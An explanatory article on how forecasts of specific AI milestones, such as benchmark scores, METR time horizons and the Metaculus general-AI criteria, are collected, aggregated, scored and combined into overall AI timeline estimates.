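# Using forecasts of specific AI milestones to estimate overall AI timelines

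## What milestone forecasts and AI timelines are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some broad level of ability, such as doing nearly all the work that people now do. A milestone forecast is about one specific, checkable achievement, such as passing a particular test or reaching a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme). Researchers collect both kinds of forecast in surveys. Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can enter a forecast, collects them year-round and computes a single "community prediction" for each question. Milestone forecasts can usually be checked within months or a few years. The broad levels of ability may be decades away, and people may go on disagreeing about whether AI has reached them, so forecasters have looked for ways to estimate AI timelines from milestone forecasts.

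### A date as a spread of probability

A forecast of a date spreads probability over many possible dates. On its help page, Metaculus tells users to do this by dragging a slider that shapes a bell curve over a range. Users can add more curves, each with its own weight, if they think the answer could fall in separate clusters.

The standard way to show the result is a cumulative curve, whose height at any date t is the probability that the event has happened by then, or F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown date of the event. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it crosses 25 and 75 percent, so half of the probability lies between the quartiles. The probability that the event happens during any period is the curve's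 height at the end of the period minus its height at the start.

A real example is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In February 2025, the community prediction from 1,499 forecasters had a lower quartile of October 2026, a median of April 2030 and an upper quartile of April 2038. In early December 2026, Metaculus still showed a median of April 2030. In the February 2025 forecast, the upper quartile was eight years after the median, while the lower quartile was only three and a half years before it. This skew is to be expected, because the event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed more or less without limit.

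The same forecast also put 1.7 percent of the probability beyond the last available date, in December 2199. That figure combines "after 2199" and "never" because, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, the platform records how much probability a forecaster puts outside the range but not how it is distributed there. This matters little when the range is that long, but it can matter a lot when the range is shorter. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers of the superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-run questions: 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. The remaining probability,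 about a quarter, covers both later dates and "never". A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the median near 2077, but this assumes that the probability rises at a constant rate between those years. An average date cannot be computed if "never" has any probability, which is a good reason to use medians and quartiles instead.

Some surveys have separate questions about whether an event will occur and when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, on one question in the institute's repeated expert survey, LEAP, the median superforecaster gave an 80 percent chance that the event would occur and 2047 as the median year. If one forecaster held both views and meant the year to apply only if the event occurs, the chance of the event by 2047 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the overall median, which allows for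 the event never occurring, would be later than 2047. Readers can easily mistake the conditional median for the overall one and end up with a date that is too early.

Survey researchers also have to build the curve from very few answers from each person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers to date, with 2,778 respondents. For its date questions, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves with a long right tail, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves date by date. The published median is the date at which this average curve crosses 50 percent. Half of the respondents received fixed years and filled in probabilities, while the other half received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and filled in years.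 For the broadest question about tasks, the group with fixed years reached 50 percent after 34 years and the group with fixed probabilities after 17. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. A published median can therefore depend a good deal on the format of the question.

### One checkable achievement, or a broad level of ability

In October 2026, a single Metaculus listing included both kinds of question. The milestone question was about one result on one test, the highest score any AI would achieve before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The median forecast was 96.5, with quartiles of 94.4 and 98.3. The general-AI question was about an overall timeline, and Metaculus has scheduled it to close in December 2199.

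Forecasters can estimate when AI will reach a given milestone or what level it will reach by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds of forecast for the time horizon, a measure from the AI-testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach a horizon of at least eight hours on software tasks, at 80 percent success, by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups forecast that the longest horizon at that success rate would be between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. A forecast date can go directly onto a timeline, but turning a forecast level into a date requires an assumption about how fast the horizon grows.

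The broad end points are harder to keep apart, partly because the same names cover different things.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is the loosest of these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of related concepts. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another definition requires the cognitive range of a well-educated adult across ten domains, and a third is based on the independent pursuit of complex goals. A forecast date for AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

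**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is the usual term in surveys of researchers. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey, uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence" and sets a lower threshold. It requires machines to collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Excluding the last tenth of tasks could make a large difference to the forecast date if the hardest ones take longest.

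Grace and colleagues define **full automation of labour** in terms of occupations instead of tasks. It arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, even though the two milestones seem almost the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The team could not explain the gap. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and may have had physical work or actual adoption in mind. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* summarises the same series of surveys differently. It combines the two framings and reports the median expert's forecast as 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103.

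**Transformative AI** is defined by its effects. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky uses the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Three years later, his colleague Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. The comparison sets a very high bar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judges that even AI surveillance that could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments would fall far short of it. In a survey after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute used a measurable definition based on economic growth. It counted transformative AI as having arrived if world output in some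 year exceeded the highest earlier annual figure by more than 15 percent.

These end points have no clear order of difficulty. AI that only complements human workers could transform the economy without reaching HLMI, so transformative AI seems easier to reach. But Hadshar reports that in that follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap systems that can fully substitute for human labour or something comparably profound, and 3.8 percent to transformative AI as defined by economic growth. During the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up had given a 50 percent chance by 2060 to a system that could pass four specified tests. Hadshar says the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. Some of the difference surely comes from the milestones themselves, though, because a system that passes four tests may not be able to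 replace most workers.

Sarma and colleagues sort the targets of AI forecasts into stages, in which a capability first exists, then is widely deployed, and then measurably changes society. These stages can be decades apart. American factories, for example, saw the main productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, the distinction between stages explains some apparent disagreements. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

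Newer forecasts often focus on when AI research will be automated, because that could speed up all later progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone as reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their individual probabilities that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

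### Why forecast the parts

The first argument for working from milestones concerns calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this requires many settled questions, but AGI can arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, and recommend that forecasters build a record on milestones due in six to 24 months. They also point out that a forecasting platform can't cleanly settle whether AGI has been reached. It has to substitute concrete conditions, and people can then dispute whether those were the right ones.

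Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that included both kinds of forecast. Participants predicted scores on five benchmarks and when HLMI would arrive. Within about a year, Epoch AI could compare the benchmark forecasts with results, and the median forecast was mostly close on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, but that forecast can't be checked yet.

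Milestones can also expose a large error early. Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI solved one in 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that forecasters that summer still gave this only a 5 percent chance of happening that year. No event so far has tested the same respondents' date for HLMI nearly as clearly.

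One objection to this method is that a concrete test is usually easier to pass than the broad ability behind it. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the dates on forecasting platforms too early. Another is that forecasters who do well on short-run questions may not do well on unprecedented events. People's forecasts for specific tasks also may not be connected to their forecasts for broad milestones. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median dates for 32 identical tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by 13 years and the one for full automation of labour by 48. Distant dates tend to move by more years than near ones, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. If respondents derived the broad dates from the tasks, it is not clear from the task forecasts how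 they did so.

### What separate forecasts leave out

Even a perfect cumulative curve for every milestone on a list would not give the date by which AI had achieved all of them, because each curve describes one event and none describes how the events depend on one another. Two events can combine in four ways, as Alexander illustrates with an election and the economy: both happen, neither does, or only one of the two does. The four probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so three numbers are needed to determine them, and separate forecasts of the two events supply only two. If each event has a 50 percent chance, for example, the chance that both occur could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent. Ten events can combine in 1,024 ways, and ten separate forecasts reveal very little about how likely each combination is.

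A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so it can supply the missing number for a pair of milestones. It also helps to know what causes progress. If cheaper computing power drives progress on most of the list, the milestones will tend to all come early or all come late. Even then, someone has to judge whether a system that has passed every test on the list has the broad ability the list is meant to represent.

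The work starts with the wording of the questions and the platform's rules for combining and scoring answers. A platform can put several criteria into one question, as Metaculus does for general AI, and let forecasters judge the combination. Anyone who works from separate milestones instead must first pick those whose outcomes would shift the overall date. Picking them takes research. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find better questions about AI risk. The next steps are to combine the dates mathematically and to check for answers that contradict one another. Once the contradictions are fixed, the forecasts can be used in a model of AI progress, and as milestones are reached or missed, the results show how far to correct the overall date.

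## How forecasting platforms write, aggregate and score milestone questions

The writer of a milestone question first decides what kind of answer forecasters can give. The simplest is yes or no by a fixed date. In 2026, Metaculus had a question on whether METR would estimate, during the year, that an AI model had a time horizon of at least three hours at 80 percent reliability. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, bet on a copy of this question, *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, and at one point put the chance at 86 percent. A yes/no question is easy to understand, but it supplies only one point on the cumulative curve, and that point is of little use if AI is almost certain to reach or miss the threshold. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has several thresholds spread over the plausible range, from 6 to 24 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about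 2.3 hours (at 50 percent success) in August 2025, so traders were in effect betting on the speed of growth, with thresholds that correspond to doubling times from nine months down to 3.7.

An open-date question produces a probability curve over possible dates. One example is Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), about the original ARC benchmark, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. It had only 19 forecasters when its estimate was June 2026. Open-date questions still need a last date, and if the event hasn't happened by then, the answer is "later". Metaculus resolved a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster as "after March 29, 2022", which gave forecasters no information about how much later the flight would be.

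The question writer can instead fix the date and leave the score open. This is useful when progress is hard to predict, because the score shows how far AI fell short of a threshold, not just that it missed. Several such questions can share a page, as in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), which covers a series of dates for a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Metaculus scores each part of a group separately and lets forecasters skip parts, so different people may forecast different dates, and a curve drawn through the forecasts may not match any one person's view.

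A conditional pair links two existing yes/no questions, a "parent" and a "child". Forecasters give the child's probability twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. Comparing the two can help identify informative milestones. When the parent resolves, Metaculus cancels the forecast for the condition that was not met and later scores the other.

### Criteria, and what happens when the benchmark disappears

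Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define every term, name a reliable data source, work through borderline cases and provide a fallback in case the source fails. They also recommend psychologist Philip Tetlock's test, which asks whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the event had happened. The question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails this test because nobody has specified how to recognise such a goal. The guidelines suggest replacing the vague question with several concrete ones.

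Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, which excludes most milestones that would require a new experiment to check. The limit is tight even for ordinary news questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert forecaster carefully settle 100 AI-written questions, which took 13 minutes each on average.

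Precise criteria can still measure the wrong thing. In a Manifold market on whether the top ARC-AGI-2 score would reach 50 percent in 2025, a trader noticed that, despite the broad title, the criteria covered only the contest's top-score prize, which required entries to be open-source and use no more than about $50 of computing. A leading company's model could have scored far higher without affecting the outcome. Other questions depend mostly on whether anyone makes the attempt. If few teams enter the yearly AI contest for the video game Angry Birds, a forecast of when AI will beat the best human players largely reflects interest in the contest rather than how hard the game is for AI.

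On Metaculus, only administrators can settle public questions. They can close a question without an answer by marking it "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or by annulling it if the facts are clear but the question rested on a mistaken assumption or failed to cover the situation. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8 percent. In their own sample of 100 questions, an expert annulled three, all because the required data was unavailable. Metaculus also annulled an AI question by the user romeodean (2024), *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?*, which had drawn eight forecasters.

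Milestone questions are especially exposed to this problem because benchmarks soon become too easy for new AI models. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged the task set behind its time horizon estimates from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The estimates for existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Within weeks the new set was too easy as well. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours at 50 percent success, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours, because the model could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* quotes a METR employee's reply to calls for longer tasks, which was that METR and Epoch AI had built some, but AI had partly mastered them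 before they were finished.

If the source for a question disappears, Metaculus looks for an equivalent and may annul the question if it finds none. If the source changes its method slightly, administrators use the new figures. After a substantial change, they try to find figures produced by the old method or a similar one. Question writers can replace these defaults with their own rules. Under the criteria for Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, an updated set of tasks counts if it is a clear successor with comparable difficulty at each task length. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* is about a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In the discussion of that market, the person responsible for settling it promised to use scores on the original problems, or a best guess from public information if those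 were unavailable.

The three-hour question had no such rule in its short public description. It resolves yes if METR publishes a high enough estimate in 2026. Read literally, it would resolve no if METR stopped publishing estimates, even if AI had passed three hours long before. One trader on Manifold doubted that METR would keep reporting the measure, but expected the question to be cancelled rather than resolved no. The doubt was reasonable, since about a dozen METR staff in an informal poll gave an average probability of only around 60 percent that METR would have a comparable figure to report at the end of 2026.

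The missing results are unlikely to be a random sample, because METR is most likely to give up on a measure when AI has become too capable for the available tasks. Annulment therefore removes some of the outcomes with the fastest progress, and a forecast that applies only if the measure survives will be too low as a forecast of AI in general. A question writer can reduce this bias by letting experts decide whether AI could have passed. One question about a school mathematics exam also counted as "yes" if a council of experts judged it 95 percent likely that a competent laboratory could build a system that achieved the required score.

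### How Metaculus computes the community prediction

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. For a yes/no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, the probability with half the weight on either side. For a date question, Metaculus combines the weighted curves into one and reports its median and quartiles.

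One eccentric forecaster cannot easily move a median. In a simplified, unweighted example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent. The median is 60 percent, and would still be 60 if the lowest forecast were 1 percent. If the person who forecast 60 percent withdraws, the median falls to 50, halfway between the remaining forecasts of 80 and 20.

With 100 forecasters, this weighting gives the newest 13 forecasts just over half of the total weight. The Metaculus question on general AI had about 1,900 forecasters in October 2026. If all their forecasts still stood, the newest 60 or so, about 3 percent, would have half of the weight. This lets the community prediction respond quickly to news, but a sudden move in the date may reflect a few dozen new forecasts while most of the earlier forecasters have not changed their minds.

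Old forecasts are another problem. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10 percent of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or confirms it. On a one-year question, that is about five weeks. But the general-AI question opened in 2020 and closes at the end of 2199, so 10 percent of its lifetime is almost 18 years. On that question, the only automatic protection against stale forecasts is that older forecasts get less weight.

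*Metaculus and medians* relays some critics' complaint that when everyone gets one vote, a person who knows a lot about a topic can't signal this with a larger bet and counts no more than someone who is guessing. Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate that weighted people by their track record, but it was barely more accurate. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. That comparison covers all topics, so it can't settle whether expertise would matter more for AI questions, but it gives little reason to distrust the simple method.

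### Scores, and questions that stay open until 2200

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The "baseline" score for a yes/no question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is that probability. A forecast of 50 percent always scores zero, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. Someone who gives 80 percent to "yes" gets 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no.

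The rule is "proper", meaning forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has an 80 percent chance can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or 28 points, by forecasting 80, but only 21 by forecasting 90. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Metaculus chose it partly for this reason, because it wants good forecasts of events with probabilities below 10 or above 90 percent. Date questions are scored similarly, using the height of the forecaster's curve at the correct date in place of p. The "peer" score is based on the difference between a person's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's, so the peer scores on each question add up to zero.

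Metaculus averages these scores over the whole period a question is open. A person scores zero for any time before their first forecast, which rewards early answers. They also score zero for any time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. Without this second rule, which may look unfair to people who were right, forecasters could cheat. A question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes at any time, but no only at the end. If Metaculus counted only the days before resolution, people could forecast nearly 100 percent at first, collect a high score if a landing came early, and lower their forecast as the deadline approached.

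On a question that stays open until 2200, the same rule nearly eliminates the reward. Suppose a person joins the general-AI question at the end of 2026 and AI meets the criteria at the end of 2030. Their forecast counts for four years out of about 179. A forecast that would earn 50 points on a question lasting exactly those four years earns about one point here. A bad forecast loses similarly few points. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy, but a careful forecast scores only slightly better than a careless one, and forecasters won't see the difference until the question resolves.

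Prize money also goes to short-term questions. In the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, participants competed for $10,000 by forecasting events in a single year. The organisers ranked them on their forecasts as of January 17, so later updates affected only the site's own leaderboards. Prizes like this give forecasters much more reason to work on short-term questions than on questions about AI in the 2040s. Forecasters may also not care about their Metaculus scores after general AI arrives, if it changes society as much as some of them expect.

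Despite weak incentives, the general-AI question had about 100 times as many forecasters as the question about the original ARC benchmark. Many people will answer an interesting question without a reward, and some no doubt think hard about it. But we can't tell from the number of forecasters how much effort each one made, or how recently.

### Why long-dated market prices mislead

Kalshi, where people trade with real money, and Manifold are instead prediction markets. Traders buy shares that pay a fixed amount, say one dollar, if an event happens. The price serves as a probability, so a share that costs 40 cents implies a chance of about 40 percent. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus isn't such a market. Its forecasters enter probabilities directly and stake nothing. A market gives more influence to people who bet more, which partly answers the complaint about equal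 votes. Someone who is confident that a price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

Traders have a good reason to buy a share only if they expect it to return at least as much as they could earn elsewhere. Suppose they agree that a milestone has a 50 percent chance of happening within ten years, and they could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A trader who will hold a "yes" share that pays $1 for the full ten years can then pay at most 0.50 / 1.04¹⁰ dollars, or about 34 cents. The same limit applies to a "no" share, which pays if the milestone doesn't happen. So neither side has a good reason to trade when the market's price for "yes" is between 34 and 66 cents. For a one-year question, the range is only 48 to 52 cents.

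The distortion is worst for unlikely events. If traders think a ten-year milestone has a 2 percent chance, a price of 30 cents is far too high, but betting against it costs 70 cents for an expected 98 cents a decade later. That is a return of about 3.4 percent a year, less than the 4 percent they could get elsewhere. Traders might still bet if they expect the price to fall soon, because they can sell before the question resolves. Platforms can also reduce the distortion by paying interest on stakes or lending the money back. Without such measures, prices on long-term questions are much less trustworthy than prices on questions that resolve within a few months.

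Play money removes the financial cost of betting on long-running questions, but a trader on Manifold could still use the same stake on questions that pay out sooner. Manifold also doesn't always resolve questions independently of Metaculus. Its market on a three-hour horizon resolves however Metaculus resolves its own version, so an error by Metaculus would make both resolutions wrong.

### When a panel decides

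Some outcomes can't be tested precisely, so question writers let people judge them. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a "resolution council" of one or more named people, whose decision is final. The XPT question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists depended on his judgment alone. On such questions, forecasters have to predict both the technology and the judge's opinion of it.

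The first round of the LEAP survey, in 2025, shows how easily the two can be confused. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but rarely solves difficult research problems. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A moderate scenario lay between them. Respondents then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of progress.

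The average expert answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it reported these figures as chances, saying that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030.

Critics objected that the panelists would only be choosing the closest of three descriptions. A panelist could choose "rapid" without believing that AI had cured any cancers, and someone who expected almost no progress had no option below "slow". A co-author of the report agreed that the results should be described with the words "best matching", but defended the short list, saying that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. People also disagreed about the slow scenario, which some thought AI had already reached in 2025 and critics considered close to AGI.

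A more basic objection was that a predicted share of panelists isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80 or 90 percent. Similarly, two respondents might both answer 30 even if one is nearly certain that 30 percent of panelists will choose "rapid" and the other thinks this only slightly more likely than not.

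The two numbers can agree. Suppose a respondent sees a 51 percent chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 49 percent chance that none do. The average share they expect is 51 percent, the same as their probability. But a respondent with the same beliefs who gives the single most likely result should answer 100. And someone who expects mixed progress and an evenly divided panel might answer 50 while giving the full rapid scenario no chance. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which of these respondents gave them.

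The report's author argued that predictions about a panel's future opinion are useful because they let researchers reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. But the predicted share of panelists who will choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement to state that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. The original figure therefore doesn't belong in a timeline estimate as a 23 percent chance of near-AGI by 2030. A better question for that purpose would be "What is the probability that more panelists will choose 'rapid' than either of the other scenarios?" The panel would still settle it, but forecasters would answer with a probability.

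### A checklist for a usable milestone question

The Metaculus question on the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 makes a good test case. In October 2026 it had 755 forecasters.

1. *Do the criteria identify one result?* "Highest score" isn't enough by itself. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the benchmark's organisers rank entries on one hidden set of puzzles during the 2026 contest and choose the winners with another. Contest entries also face limits that companies' own models may not. A forecaster needs to know which set counts and whether there is a limit on cost.

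2. *Will someone run the test and publish the result in time?* Probably. The contest offers $700,000 in prizes, which gives teams a reason to try. But this is the last year in which ARC Prize will use ARC-AGI-2 in an official contest on the competition site Kaggle, so the same question about 2028 would be much riskier.

3. *Is there a rule for a changed or missing benchmark?* A question with a deadline this close can probably rely on Metaculus' default rules. A longer one should specify whether a successor such as a harder set of puzzles counts, and what happens if nobody tests the best models.

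4. *Will the answer arrive soon enough for scores to matter?* Yes. The deadline is the end of 2026, and because the question is about the highest score over a fixed period, it can't resolve early and lose most of its scoring time.

5. *Could the result still surprise anyone?* Hardly. The quartiles of the Metaculus forecast were only about four points apart, and no system can score above 100. The question can still show who forecasts benchmark scores well, but even a perfect score would be only a few points above the median, too small a surprise to move an overall timeline by much.

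## Turning several criteria into one date: the two Metaculus general-AI questions

The two most cited AI timeline questions on Metaculus each combine four criteria. For either question to resolve, a single AI system has to meet all four, and someone has to describe the system publicly. Forecasters enter one date for the whole list, so they have to judge each criterion, guess which one AI will meet last, and allow for the chance that nobody will run the tests.

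### The "weakly general" question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters when someone would publicly announce such a system. A typical college-educated person was supposed to find all four criteria easy. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces them as they stood in March 2023:

1. *Conversation.* The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
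2. *Common sense.* It scores at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. These puzzles depend on working out what an ambiguous word refers to.
3. *School mathematics.* It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
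4. *A video game.* It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued that the Atari game was the only criterion left to meet. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd schema criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion. Smith (2026), in *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, quotes his remark that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", meaning that an AI company could work on the game and meet the last criterion.

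Mollick's tally is a reasonable summary of what AI can do, but it leaves out some of the conditions. The Winograd criterion is the least problematic. GPT-3's success on the original puzzles may not have met the requirement for a "robust version", but current models can almost certainly score 90 percent on one.

The SAT criterion is hard to meet because it limits how many SAT papers can be in the training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a school exam is no test of its ability. The limit made sense in 2020 as a way to stop a system from memorising the exam, and it still allows training on other mathematics problems. But companies now train their models on huge amounts of web text, which probably includes far more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. To meet the criterion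 as written, a company might have to filter its data and train a new model. Otherwise, the people who settle the question would have to overlook the limit.

The Turing test is harder to judge. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest that began in 1990, and its silver medal was for a program that could fool the judges in a text conversation. The contest has since ended, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous". The weakly general question accepts any test of the same type, so it doesn't depend on the contest, but forecasters have to decide what counts as the same type. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, partly because judges in past contests gave the programs Winograd puzzles.

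The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from an experiment in which people chatted with a person and a machine and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. The test lasted only five minutes, as a trader on Manifold pointed out. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, so judges can keep looking for a weakness. One that is easy to find is that most commercial chatbots refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, in a way that no ordinary person would. GPT-4.5 passed only when the researchers told it to act like a person. A company could build a version that hides such refusals and pretends to be human, but companies have little commercial reason to do so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, could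 cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's test.

Specialised systems mastered Montezuma's Revenge years ago. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* describes one that usually found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally found them all. NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps* recounts how Uber's Go-Explore algorithms later beat the human world record. But these systems couldn't sit an SAT or hold a conversation. The best recent evidence about general models is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that an AI has to explore without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96 percent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. These results make success at Montezuma's Revenge look likely, though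 the game also requires precise timing. The criteria limit a model's exposure to SAT papers, but they don't rule out a model that has read walkthroughs of the game.

### What counts as one system

Mollick's three passes came from three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. This hardly matters for exams, because newer models usually do better than older ones. It matters more for the Turing test, where a newer model may be more capable but more likely to refuse to pose as human. AGI Society makes a similar point about the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. An internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the discovery isn't evidence of what Astra can do by itself.

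Our World in Data also reproduces a rule that the system must be "unified", which is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind a single interface. For example, the system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

Some cases are unclear. A language model might write a small program, train it to play the game and report on its progress. This would look like one system to the user, but a specialised part would play the game. Or a company could fine-tune a single network on exactly these four tasks. That network would have no separate parts, but it might be worse than the original model at everything else, and the rule also requires "a single system applicable to many problems". Some forecasters take the rule seriously. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because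 of the Atari game and the unified-system requirement.

### The "general" question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher bar seven months later. The same "unified" rule applies, but the tasks only have to be ones that at least some humans can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces an older version of the criteria:

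1. *Conversation.* The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include text, images and audio. The judges' instructions are to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
2. *Robotics.* Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. Again, one demonstration is enough.
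3. *Knowledge.* On a large set of exam questions compiled by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it averages at least 90 percent and scores at least 75 percent in every subject.
4. *Programming.* It solves at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, counting only its first answer to each.

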